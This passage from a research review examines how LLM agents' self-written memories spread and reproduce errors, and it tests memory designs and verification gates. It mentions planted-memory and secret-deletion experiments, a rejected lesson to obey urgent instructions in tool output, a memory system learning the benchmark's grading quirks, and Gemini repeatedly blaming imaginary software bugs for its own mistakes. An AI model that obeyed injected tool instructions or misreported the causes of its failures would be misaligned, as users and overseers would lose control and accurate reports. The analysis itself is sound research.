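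LUCID also missed many wrong memories. It would not have caught the query that counts cancelled orders, because that query runs without errors, returns a plausible number and contains nothing that looks copied.

### Did the errors multiply?

Asadolahi and colleagues also looked for signs that wrong memories had led to new mistakes. The self-graded agent failed 32 per cent of the time when none of the four memories it retrieved was a wrong one marked as correct, and 61 per cent of the time when all four were. The researchers fitted a line to the data and found that the failure rate rose by 3.8 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of such memories (a slope of 0.38).

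Difficult questions could produce the same pattern. If a database has a confusing column, the agent may fail every question about it, with or without memory, and will retrieve its earlier failures each time. The relationship held within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, which is some evidence against this explanation, but some questions can still be harder than others at the same level.

A further analysis adds to this doubt. The researchers recalculated the slope as if the agent had retrieved eight memories instead of four, without running the agent again. The slope rose to 0.44, even though the four extra memories can't have misled the agent, which never saw them. The increase is small and may be due to chance, but it fits the idea that retrieving wrong memories is partly a sign that the agent finds the question hard. A better test would be to check whether the agent without memory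 also failed more often on the questions for which the agent with memory retrieved wrong memories.

The argument that errors compound depends on a second theorem, which models p, the share of wrong memories among those marked correct. The agent's failure rate is e₀ + κp, where e₀ is the rate with a clean memory and κ is how steeply the rate rises with p. The agent marks some of its failures as correct, which changes p and therefore the failure rate, until p settles at a stable value. With the slope, failure rate and grading figures from BIRD, the model predicts that 45 per cent of the memories marked correct will be wrong. The actual figure was 42 per cent. Without the feedback from memory to behaviour, the model predicts 28 per cent, and the researchers conclude that reuse multiplied the share of wrong memories by about 1.6.

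The 28 per cent assumes that an agent without this feedback would fail on 32 per cent of questions, but the agent with no memory failed on 47.6 per cent. If it had graded its queries as leniently, it would have accepted wrong queries on 0.476 × 0.76 ≈ 36 per cent of questions and right ones on 0.524 × 0.90 ≈ 47 per cent. About 43 per cent of its accepted queries would have been wrong, almost exactly the share in the self-graded memory. Lenient grading is therefore enough to explain how many wrong memories the agent trusted, so the match with the model isn't evidence that wrong memories had multiplied.

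Wrong memories may still have made the agent improve less than it would have with a clean memory, and LUCID's results suggest that they did. To show that errors multiplied, someone would have to trace individual mistakes from one query to the later ones that copied them. Asadolahi and colleagues have released the record of every episode, which should make that possible.

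## Errors that return after the faulty entry is deleted

Suppose the agent with the sales database also writes rules, and someone finds a wrong one and deletes it. The mistake can still come back:

1. In March, the agent stores the rule "To count completed orders, count the month's rows."
2. In April, it follows the rule and includes cancelled orders in the total. Nobody notices, and the system stores the attempt as a success.
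3. A developer spots the rule and deletes it.
4. In May, the system gives the model recent successful attempts, including April's, and asks for lessons. The deleted rule isn't among them, but the model sees a query that counted rows and apparently worked. It writes, "Order totals are the row count, filtered by date."
5. In June, the agent follows the new rule and counts cancelled orders again.

In April, the stored rule misled the agent directly, which is error propagation. In May, the model wrote the same mistake into a new rule, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang et al., October 2026) calls error reproduction. If the agent had copied the April query without writing a new rule, that would also have been error propagation, but from a trajectory instead of a rule.

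Many memory systems show a model its older memories while it writes new ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting an original message did not delete the memories based on it.

A mistake is most likely to return this way if the outcome doesn't reveal it. When a rule causes a failure that the agent detects, the attempts are stored as failures, and a model that reads them may write a warning. But the cancelled orders were mistaken for a success. A pointless step could also return this way if the task succeeds despite it.

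Wang and colleagues split the process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records a model reads include one made with a faulty rule in context, α the chance that the model then writes a faulty rule, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance of all three is qαη, which with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 is 18 per cent each time the model writes a lesson.

A high α doesn't show that the old rule caused the new one, because the model might write faulty rules just as often from clean records. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that told an agent reading paged results to stop when a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. The system had merged this rule from several similar lessons, which can't have inherited the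 mistake from the rule because they all came from attempts made before it existed. If someone deleted the rule, the model might write it again.

### Four ways to use the same experience

Wang and colleagues compared four memory designs:

- Trajectory memory stores past attempts and shows the agent similar ones.
- Abstraction memory stores rules, summaries and skills drawn from the attempts.
- Joint memory stores and retrieves both.
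- Anti-Persistence, the researchers' own design, stores only attempts and outcomes. Before a task, a model can turn similar attempts into action patterns, a plan or warnings. The system discards this guidance when the task ends.

They tested the designs with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. These are the average success rates after the last round, with each benchmark given equal weight:

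| Model | No memory | Trajectories | Abstractions | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5% | 59.6% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 53.4% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence scored highest in seven of the nine model-benchmark combinations. It also made slightly fewer model calls per task than trajectory memory (9.3 compared with 9.5). But its lead over joint memory was 18.6 points with Llama and 0.6 with Gemma. On average, stored abstractions still worked better than no memory, but not as well as stored attempts.

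Stored errors can't explain the whole result. Neither trajectory memory nor Anti-Persistence keeps rules, yet trajectory memory scored 6.4 points lower. That gap must come from something else, such as the guidance itself or the selector that chooses the kind of guidance.

Some of the lead may also come from a favourable choice of settings. Wang and colleagues tested eight alternative versions of Anti-Persistence with Qwen, varying how many past attempts or outcomes the system used and how quickly it discounted old results. All eight scored higher than trajectory memory on ALFWorld (86.0 to 92.0 per cent, compared with 84.4) but lower on WebShop (44.7 to 50.0 per cent, compared with 50.7).

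The results for one of the nine combinations, Llama on ScienceWorld, look faulty. The agent with joint memory succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time and called the model an average of 1.15 times per task, compared with 5.25 times with trajectory memory. The published spread across the three runs is possible only if at least one run averaged fewer than one call per task, so the agent must have ended some tasks without calling the model. A technical fault could cause that, but a bad rule can't, because the model has to read a rule before it can follow it. Abstraction memory shows the same pattern. Leaving this combination out reduces Anti-Persistence's lead over joint memory only from 10.6 to about 9 points.

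### Keeping or discarding the same guidance

A narrower comparison better isolates the effect of storage. In both versions, the model wrote guidance for the current task and the agent used it. One version then discarded the guidance, while the other stored it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Kept | Advantage of discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
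| Llama, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 points |

The agent did worse in all four cases when it kept the guidance. With Llama on ALFWorld, it scored below the 29.3 per cent it achieved with no memory.

However, the model had written each piece of guidance for one particular task. Even correct guidance may not apply when the agent retrieves it for another task, and it takes up space in the context. If the guidance was wrong, rereading it propagates the error. Both versions kept the attempts, so the agent could reproduce errors in either one. The comparison is good evidence against storing this kind of guidance, but it doesn't show that deleted errors return.

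Wang and colleagues also tested how incorrect skills affect an agent that reads them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule for the same purpose. Qwen then attempted 30 tasks and completed 23 per cent with no skills, 40 per cent with the correct skills and 20 per cent with the incorrect ones.

The agent completed about 7 of 30 tasks with no skills, 12 with correct skills and 6 with wrong ones, so the wrong skills left it with roughly one fewer success than having none. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical AppWorld runs with another model, about 32 of 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse. At that rate, about 6 of 30 would change between identical runs. Even the gain from correct skills is uncertain. If they rescued five tasks and spoiled none, chance alone would still produce a result that lopsided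 about 6 per cent of the time. The skills also stayed fixed throughout, so no error could be copied into new ones.

In a test on WebShop, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before the system stored it. This raised abstraction memory's success rate from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But when the researchers added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. The agent may have followed the general skills instead of better guidance written for the task. Without figures for separate runs, it is hard to know how much of either change was due to chance.

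### Do faulty rules have faulty descendants?

The most direct evidence that errors reproduce is an audit that traced which stored abstractions descended from which others. For each abstraction, Wang and colleagues compared the agent's success rate on test tasks where it had retrieved the abstraction with its success rate on tasks where it hadn't. They flagged the abstraction if the agent had retrieved it at least three times and succeeded at a rate at least 5 points lower with it.

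They then identified each abstraction's parents. An older abstraction counts as a parent if it was in the agent's context during the attempt from which the model later drew the new one. In most of the six combinations they examined, abstractions with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, with Llama on ALFWorld.

Wang and colleagues say this association doesn't establish a causal effect. They give no group sizes, can't say how the error bars were calculated, and haven't checked the totals against the detailed logs.

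The flags are weak evidence of harm. If an agent succeeds at 40 per cent of tasks, a harmless rule that it retrieves three times has a 65 per cent chance of getting a flag, because one success in three is already more than 5 points below the agent's average. Chance alone wouldn't link flags on parents to flags on their descendants, but difficult tasks could, just as difficult questions could explain the pattern in the BIRD results. If an agent nearly always fails when it has to move two objects, its old and new rules about moving two objects will all get flags, whatever they contain. If the agent retrieves a parent and its descendant together, a single failure counts against both.

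### When researchers delete a planted memory

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, copied its records into a summary, then deleted the original record to test whether the secret remained. When asked once, a small Qwen model revealed the exact secret in 68 per cent of cases in one test set and 64 per cent in another. Agents that had never received the secret revealed it in none of 200 cases in either set.

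The summary contained the old records word for word, so these results show that deletion can miss a copy, but not that a model will write the deleted information again. But Saleh and colleagues also tested what happened when the agent could save the secret after recovering it. In one set of 76 cases, the agent produced the secret again in a new session 64 times without the extra save and all 76 times with it. With two other models, the effect was small or absent.

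Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, planted faulty memories in 150 cases involving shopping, travel and customer support. One repair method deleted the memories the agent had retrieved and produced a new answer. When that answer was right, the researchers repeated the request in a fresh session, and 43.1 per cent of these corrected cases failed again. But after a full memory reset, which left no planted memories, 19.7 per cent of the corrected cases still failed again.

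Some of these failures have a simpler cause than a returning error. The first method missed about 12 per cent of the planted memories, and the researchers also counted an answer as a failure if it lacked a required fact. *StateWise* (2026) similarly reports that removing a wrong record reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed. A low success rate after deletion therefore doesn't prove that an error has come back.

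*KEEPER* (2026) describes one error that returned. An agent was in the kitchen, but its memory recorded it as being in the bathroom. An update corrected the location, but the memory later became wrong again. This case shows that a correction may not last, but it doesn't show whether the first mistake caused the second.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) also provides evidence that correcting an entry can work. It examines agents that accept a user's claim and save it in their notes. When the user took the claim back in conversation, one agent's later failure rate fell only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent. Two turns spent editing the notes brought the rate below a reference level of 30.0 per cent. However, the correction came before the next conversation, so the claim had little time to affect other records.

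### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether errors reproduce, researchers could plant one that the model would almost never make by itself. In ALFWorld, it could be a rule to open and close a particular drawer before heating anything. The step is useless but harmless, so the agent can still succeed. The experiment would go like this:

1. Store the rule and let the agent complete a series of tasks, so that its successful attempts include the drawer.
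2. Delete the rule and every rewritten version of it.
3. Have the model write new rules from the stored attempts. Show the agent only these rules, so that it can't copy the drawer step from an old attempt.
4. Over several rounds, count how many new rules mention the drawer and how often the agent opens it.

A second agent would do the same tasks but never have the rule. A third would start with the rule, but the researchers would then delete the rule and replace the agent's stored attempts with the second agent's. If the drawer step returned only in the first agent's rules, that agent's old attempts must have been the source. If the step returned in 10 per cent of runs, the researchers would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 30 runs.

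Methods for tracing errors through an agent's memory already exist. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) describes planting invented phrases, so any that reappear must have come from the agent's memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) pairs each planted error with a harmless edit as a control. In its tests, false values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points compared with the control edits, and 80 per cent of the false values were still in memory at the end of the dialogue.

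A model might discard an odd rule about a drawer but keep a mistake that looks sensible. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with a plausible error, such as the rule about result pages. The agent that never had the rule will sometimes make that mistake too, so only cases beyond that agent's rate would count as reproduction.

A longer run would show whether the error spreads or dies out. It would spread if each faulty rule led, on average, to more than one new faulty rule before it left memory, and die out if it led to fewer. Wang and colleagues' α measures how often a single round of writing produces a faulty rule, so it can't be used to determine how many new faulty rules each one leads to.

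## Whether self-written memory helps over long runs

A memory's net benefit, with its sound and false lessons taken together, is the score an agent gets with it minus the score the same model gets without it:

Δ = score(model, tasks, memory) − score(model, tasks, no memory)

If Δ is negative, the agent would have done better to learn nothing.

A fair comparison also has to count the tokens that memory systems use to judge attempts, write lessons and read them back. Suppose memory raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent but doubles the cost of each task. For the same money, the agent without memory could try every task twice and, if the attempts were independent, would succeed at least once 75 per cent of the time. This helps only if something, such as a software project's own tests, shows which attempt succeeded.

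In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) compared a plain agent with three memory systems, including ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM). They used WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. The memory systems were allowed up to 10 steps per task, and the plain agent up to 15. The plain agent did best with all three models tested. With Gemini 3 Flash, it completed 44.8 per cent of tasks using about 74,000 tokens each, while the memory systems completed 39.3 to 41.0 per cent using 83,000 to 107,000. On a set of office tasks, the plain agent only tied with ReasoningBank, at 55.6 per cent.

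The researchers also removed duplicated text from the pages the plain agent read, which gave it another advantage. They didn't test a plain agent with 10 steps, so their results show that extra steps were a better use of tokens than memory, but not whether memory helped at all.

### Five methods on three models

*AgentStream* directly measures the net benefit of five methods: ACE, ReasoningBank, A-Mem, a skill library called AutoSkill, and a "harness" method that revises the agent's instructions, skills and memory together. The agents attempted 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, which cover everyday apps, function calls, web research, expert questions, software repair and telecom support. They never learned the true outcomes, so they relied on their own assessments and on what they saw when their actions ran.

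The researchers tested each of the five methods in three arrangements: a separate memory for each benchmark, one memory carried over from benchmark to benchmark, and all 300 tasks shuffled together. This gave 15 set-ups for each model, and they ran each one with three random task orders.

| Model | No memory | Range with memory | Set-ups that beat no memory | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
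| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | 42.4–50.4% | 4 of 15 | −0.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 56.4–62.0% | 14 of 15 | +2.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | 61.9–67.0% | 13 of 15 | +1.2 points |

The average gain over all three models is about one point. The researchers conclude that a model needs a minimum level of capability to benefit at all, and that above that level the benefit doesn't rise steadily with capability. They suggest that a weak model fails too often to collect useful experience.

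That explanation doesn't fit all of the data. Without memory, GPT-5.4 had the highest AppWorld score of the three models, yet it scored lower with memory in all 15 set-ups, by about 6 points on average. It ranks as the weakest model mainly because of its results on expert questions and telecom support.

Task order also made a large difference. When GPT-5.4 used ACE and carried its memory from one benchmark to the next, its average score was 38.5, 46.1 or 48.8 per cent, depending on the order. With A-Mem, its telecom score was 12 per cent in one order and 84 per cent in another. A bad lesson learned early could cause such gaps, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether that happened.

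The scores without memory are identical for all three orders, which suggests that the researchers ran each model without memory only once. If that run was unlucky, all 15 set-ups would look better than they were, so the results of 14 of 15 and 13 of 15 are weaker evidence than they seem. The risk is considerable because most of each model's gain comes from a single benchmark. Web research accounts for about 1.7 of Gemini's 2.4 points, and Gemini's score on it without memory was 34 per cent, or 17 of 50 tasks. Telecom support accounts for 1.1 of Opus's 1.2 points.

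The results for mixed tasks fit earlier experiments on lessons with the wrong scope. ACE, which puts its playbook into the context for every task, gained 2.3 points on average when each benchmark had its own playbook, but lost 1.3 when the researchers shuffled the benchmarks' tasks together. A-Mem, which retrieves only entries related to the current task, gained about 2 points either way.

Memory sometimes saved money too. In one evaluation, running Gemini with ReasoningBank cost 64 per cent as much as running it without memory, partly because it needed fewer steps. But running GPT-5.4 with A-Mem cost nearly six times as much as running it without A-Mem.

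### What repeated attempts can and can't do

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hippo* that a memory system should have to beat simple retries. On four WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3 per cent of attempts. With eight attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 73.6 per cent of tasks.

The agent failed all eight attempts at about a quarter of the tasks. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the eight would have succeeded on nearly every task. Retrying helps when a failure was bad luck, but not when the agent keeps making the same mistake, so a good lesson can help most with these repeated failures.

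*The Compliance Trap* (2026) found even smaller gains from retries on 231 long tasks. One more attempt without memory raised three models' success rates by 2.0 to 2.7 points, while one more attempt with helpful memories raised them by 19.7 to 31.2 points. Helpful memories can therefore add a lot, but an agent that writes its own doesn't know which ones are helpful.

Hippo, the system that Song and colleagues built, makes eight attempts at each task. A judge looks for attempts that failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons, and the model then compares all eight to write one lesson with explicit conditions for its use. These are the success rates per attempt on all five WebArena sites:

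| Model | No memory | More steps | AWM | ReasoningBank | Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 65.1% | 64.0% | 64.4% | 72.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 36.4% | 33.3% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.0% | 41.9% | 37.1% | 39.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 43.6% |

AWM lowered the score slightly with every model, and ReasoningBank raised it by at most 1.5 points. Both systems received the official outcomes and reference answers when they wrote their lessons, so the agent misjudging its own attempts can't explain why neither system helped much.

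Hippo's judge also saw the reference answers, and some of Hippo's gain came from learning how the benchmark grades answers. One task asks how much a customer spent on home decoration on a certain day. Without memory, the agent gave the price of the item, $260.69, in all eight attempts. The benchmark's answer was $265.69, which includes a share of the shipping, though a real customer could have meant either figure. An earlier lesson was to add shipping, and with that lesson all eight attempts were marked correct.

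The results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, are better evidence because the judge had no access to the outcome or the reference solution. Hippo still raised the success rates of the four models by 7 to 8 points. This suggests that an agent can benefit from self-written lessons without being given the true outcomes, if it compares several attempts before writing a lesson.

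The comparisons are expensive. On WebArena, Hippo's eight attempts and memory work cost $2.17 per task, compared with $1.93 for eight attempts without memory. Hippo therefore costs about nine times as much as a single attempt without memory.

The evidence for Hippo is incomplete by the test that Song and colleagues propose. Hippo's average success rate per attempt on the four sites is 71.8 per cent, slightly below the 73.6 per cent that the agent without memory reached in eight tries. A fair comparison would use Hippo's own success rate in eight tries, which must be at least as high as its rate per attempt. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) directly compares another memory system with repeated attempts. Its agent scored higher on average than one that made several attempts, and used 2.9 to 4.8 million tokens rather than 8.2 to 10.0 million.

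### When gains wear off

Song and colleagues also followed GPT-5.6 Sol through a long series of coding tasks. At intervals, they tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks it had never seen. AWM and ReasoningBank helped at first, but agents using either one eventually scored below the agent without memory on both sets. *COUNTERMEM* reports a similar rise and fall for ReasoningBank on new tasks.

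After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86 per cent of the old tasks and 82 per cent of the new ones, while the best of the other memory systems solved 62 and 60 per cent. Hippo's memory held 83 entries, compared with 270 for AWM and 665 for ReasoningBank. The gaps in tasks solved are large, though the series used one model and one task order, and each task in a test set counts for two percentage points.

Song and colleagues suggest that the decline may happen because new entries crowd useful old ones out of the search results, or because the agent keeps retrieving false lessons. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but an early version of Hippo gives an example of a false lesson.

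In one task, an agent had to find which of a user's software projects had more than 100 stars, and the reference answer was "N/A". The system stored a lesson to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" in all 24 attempts, although suitable projects existed. The researchers then changed the system so that it excluded lucky successes and no longer gave the reference answer to the model that writes lessons. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The researchers made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

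WebArena's grader had accepted 7,937 recorded attempts, and the judge flagged 412 of them (about 5%) as lucky successes, meaning they were correct for the wrong reasons. In 345 of the 412, the agent hadn't given any answer.

Song and colleagues conclude that agents need to consolidate their memories. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' advice to consolidate less, but the experiments agree better than the advice does. These are the WebArena results for different ways of updating Hippo's memory:

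| How the system writes and updates lessons | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Summarise each attempt separately, only add entries | 61.3% |
| Compare attempts, only add entries | 70.1% |
| Compare attempts, edit and merge old entries | 54.6% |
| Compare attempts, add and delete whole entries (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Editing old entries lowered the agent's score to almost 10 points below its score without memory. This matches the puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Both groups also got better lessons when the model saw more evidence before writing. The term "consolidation" covers both comparing episodes before writing a lesson, which the evidence favours, and repeatedly rewording the lesson afterwards, which the evidence counts against.

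Deleting outdated entries helped more as the memory grew. It raised the WebArena score by only 2.8 points, but after 400 coding tasks the full system scored 14 points higher than an add-only version on old tasks and 16 points higher on new ones.

Strong models may need less prepared memory of any kind. In *MemoryTax* (2026), a memory system that extracts facts in advance did better than giving the model the full text only when the model was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and weak. With Claude Opus 5.5, a coding agent that searched the raw record gave the best accuracy for its cost. The test used a single conversation and covered facts rather than lessons.

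### Cases outside the benchmarks

These benchmarks consist of many short tasks. A model playing a Pokémon game has one task that lasts for days and far exceeds its context, so it depends on summaries and notes about its progress.

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Gemini became fixated on getting tea for a thirsty guard who blocks the way. The player needs the tea in later remakes of the game, but it doesn't exist in the original, which Gemini was playing. The mistake seems to have come from its training rather than its experience in the game. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for false information spreading through the model's written goals and summary, and says this often takes a very long time to undo. For a second run, the developers told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it already knew about the game.

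While playing Pokémon, Claude deleted correct notes because it wrongly believed it had succeeded. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, David Hershey, who ran the project at Anthropic, discusses Claude's attempts to get through a cave called Mt. Moon. In its third run, Claude deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which returned it to a nearby Pokémon Center. It thought it had got through the cave, so it deleted all its notes on it. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a post about the public stream, reports that Claude had been stuck in the cave for 24 hours by then, and that it had needed 78 hours to get out in its second run. It isn't clear how much the missing notes delayed Claude. A second model helped maintain the notes, but this didn't prevent the deletion.

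In the AI Village, an experiment run by AI Digest, agents work on shared goals for months, each with its own computer. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, each agent summarises every session for its long-term memory. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly blamed software faults for its problems. It once led the other agents in a week of debugging, during which they documented 26 supposed bugs, and it developed its own vocabulary for such failures.

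The Village's director eventually explained that the problems were mainly user error. Gemini recorded this in its memory as the "Day 252 Operational Reset" and described its earlier ideas as flawed. By the day count in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, Day 252 fell in December 2025, about three weeks into a blogging project in which Gemini had published two posts titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure". During a later chess tournament, it again asked for help with "game-breaking bugs", so recording the correction had not permanently stopped it from blaming bugs. An old note may have survived, or the model may tend to blame its tools whatever its notes contain.

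These cases confirm that false beliefs can last a long time outside benchmarks, but we can't tell from them how often this happens. People are more likely to write about an agent that gets stuck in a cave for three days than about the thousands of notes that were correct. None of the cases includes a matching run without notes, so they don't measure the net benefit of keeping notes. That benefit could be large even when some notes are badly wrong, because an agent without notes would lose track of its earlier progress in a game this long. Researchers could measure it by restarting the same game several times from one saved position, with the agent's notes left as they were, corrected or removed.

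## Tests a lesson must pass before it is stored

Most of the systems described so far store a lesson as soon as a model has written it. A verification gate is a test that the lesson has to pass first.

A lesson can rest on a misjudged outcome, name the wrong cause, or apply too broadly or too narrowly. A lesson that was right when the agent stored it can also go stale if something changes, such as a website's layout. Tests differ in which of these mistakes they can catch.

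| What the gate checks | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format: the lesson has all the required parts | Missing conditions | Any false claim in a complete lesson |
| Approval: a model finds the lesson convincing | Contradictions, obvious errors | Errors the model itself believes |
| Execution: the stored code runs and passes tests | Broken code | Wrong causes, cases the tests leave out |
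| Replay: the lesson makes a difference on the task it came from | Lessons with no effect | Lessons that are too broad |
| Gain: the lesson helps on new tasks | Wrong causes, lessons that are too narrow | Harm on other tasks |
| Harm: the agent does no worse on near misses and solved tasks | Lessons that are too broad | Harm in cases nobody thought to test |

A test can catch a lesson based on a wrongly judged outcome only if its verdict is more reliable than the original one. If a judge missed that the agent had changed the wrong guest's booking, it will probably miss this again in a replay. No test before storage can catch a lesson that will later go out of date, because the lesson is still correct at that point, but a system can keep the test and run it again later.

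The useless lesson from the flaky upload, that the server needs an extra line in the request header, would pass the first three gates. It is complete, it sounds plausible, and the code that adds the line runs without errors. If the agent replays the upload once with the line and once without, there is a 21 per cent chance that only the upload with the line succeeds, which would look like confirmation. Repeated trials on new uploads would show that the line makes no difference. Tests for harm would not catch the lesson, because the line is harmless.

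### Treating a lesson as a hypothesis

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, describe Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), which combines most of these tests. A model writes each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts. One example concerns flight bookings:

- Precondition: the user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, the destination and both dates.
- Change in behaviour: select "round trip" before searching, and fill in both dates.
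- Expected effect: the search contains both dates and the round-trip setting.
- Checker: a program that inspects the booking database.

The system applies the lesson temporarily and tests it on tasks called probes. These come from the agent's past tasks, variations on the task that led to the lesson, and cases that a model invents. The system uses only probes that a program can score.

Let Δ be the agent's score on a probe with the lesson minus its score without it, where scores run from 0 to 1. The system calculates three numbers:

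- G, the gain, is the average Δ on 8 tasks that the lesson should help with.
- F, the failure rate, is the share of 16 riskier tasks, mostly near misses, on which the score falls or the expected effect doesn't appear.
- D, the damage, is the average loss on 16 tasks the agent already solves, with any improvement counted as zero.

By default, it stores the lesson if

G ≥ 0.03, F ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01

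One failure in 16 is 6.25 per cent, so the limit on F allows no failures. If the system applied the definition of F literally, it would also reject sound lessons. For example, a one-way booking is a near miss for the round-trip rule, and an agent that handles it correctly won't produce the expected effect. Presumably the system checks for the effect only where the lesson applies.

If a lesson has enough gain but fails the other tests, the system tries once to narrow its precondition. In one case, the agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This failed on 3 of the 16 riskier tasks, such as requests to create a second event. The narrower version applied only when exactly one event matched and the user had asked to change its time. It passed all 16, but its gain fell from 10.4 to 7.6 points.

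The system rejected the lesson that an agent should follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. The lesson had helped on several tasks, but it failed on 5 of 16 probes, and no narrower condition separated the cases where it worked from those where it failed.

### What Tang and colleagues found

The design grew out of a preliminary study of free-text lessons. Tang and colleagues compared an agent's scores with and without each lesson on four groups of tasks: small variations of the original task, new tasks that called for the same approach, tasks that only looked similar, and tasks the agent had solved before. Lessons often helped on the new tasks but did harm on those that only looked similar, and broadly worded lessons did the most harm.

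Errors accumulated as the agent added more lessons, even when it kept only lessons that had improved its score on the original task. This is evidence against using a rerun of that task as the only test before storing a lesson. Adding conditions to some of the harmful lessons reduced the harm and kept some of their benefit. The written account doesn't say how large these effects were or how many lessons there were, so it supports the direction of the effects but not their importance.

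The main experiments cover web browsing, everyday apps, customer service and other tasks. These are some of the scores:

| Agent and model | WebArena | AppWorld | τ-bench, retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, GPT-4o | 18.1% | 39.5% | 55.8% |
| FGSE, GPT-4o | 39.2% | 76.6% | 71.6% |
| ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.4% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| FGSE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.8% | 78.8% | 72.4% |

These gains are surprisingly large. With FGSE, the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 74.4 per cent on AppWorld, nearly twice the score of GPT-4o without memory. The published comparison has no result for DeepSeek-V3.1 without memory or examples, so it doesn't show how much that model gained overall.

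Removing one part of the gate at a time shows more clearly what each part does. An update counts as harmful here if the agent does worse with it on tasks set aside for checking.

| Version (DeepSeek-V3.1) | WebArena | AppWorld | Harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| Free text instead of the four parts | 35.6% | 72.9% | 11.3% |
| No tasks the lesson should help with | 36.8% | 74.9% | 8.2% |
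| No near misses and other risky tasks | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| No previously solved tasks | 38.2% | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 75.4% | 4.4% |
| A model's judgement instead of programmed checks | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |

Replacing the programmed checks with a model's judgement reduced performance on both benchmarks more than leaving out any one set of probes did. Writing lessons with explicit conditions mattered most, which fits the earlier evidence about lessons that lose their scope.

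But every reduced version scored at least 9 points higher than ACE on WebArena. No single part of the gate accounts for most of that lead. The parts may overlap, so that the others compensate when one is missing, or FGSE may have had some advantage unrelated to testing.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. A gate that tested only for gain would have stored another 101 that the system rejected as too risky, with an average failure rate of 22.8 per cent.

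Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The 104 stored lessons had an average failure rate of 1.28 per cent, which is impossible if none of their 16 probes failed, so that run must have used other settings or measured failures on other tasks. The paper also reports harmful updates for agents that only call tools (16.9 per cent in one case) but does not explain what those agents were updating. For web tasks, it counts more runs of the checkers (110,000) than calls to the model (78,000), although an agent normally needs several calls to produce a result to check. Until someone else runs FGSE, comparisons between its versions are safer to rely on than its lead over other systems.

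### How much a clean test proves

A lesson that passes every probe may still fail often. If none of n independent probes fails, the highest true failure rate that the result leaves open, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A lesson that fails about 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20 probes.

| Probes, all passed | Failure rate still possible | Chance that a lesson failing one time in ten passes |
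|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 17% | 19% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

FGSE would therefore need 59 clean probes, not 16, to show that a lesson's true failure rate is below its limit of 5 per cent. The bound also applies only to tasks like the probes. Because the system chooses risky tasks as probes, a lesson may fail less often in ordinary use. But it may also fail on kinds of task the probes didn't include.

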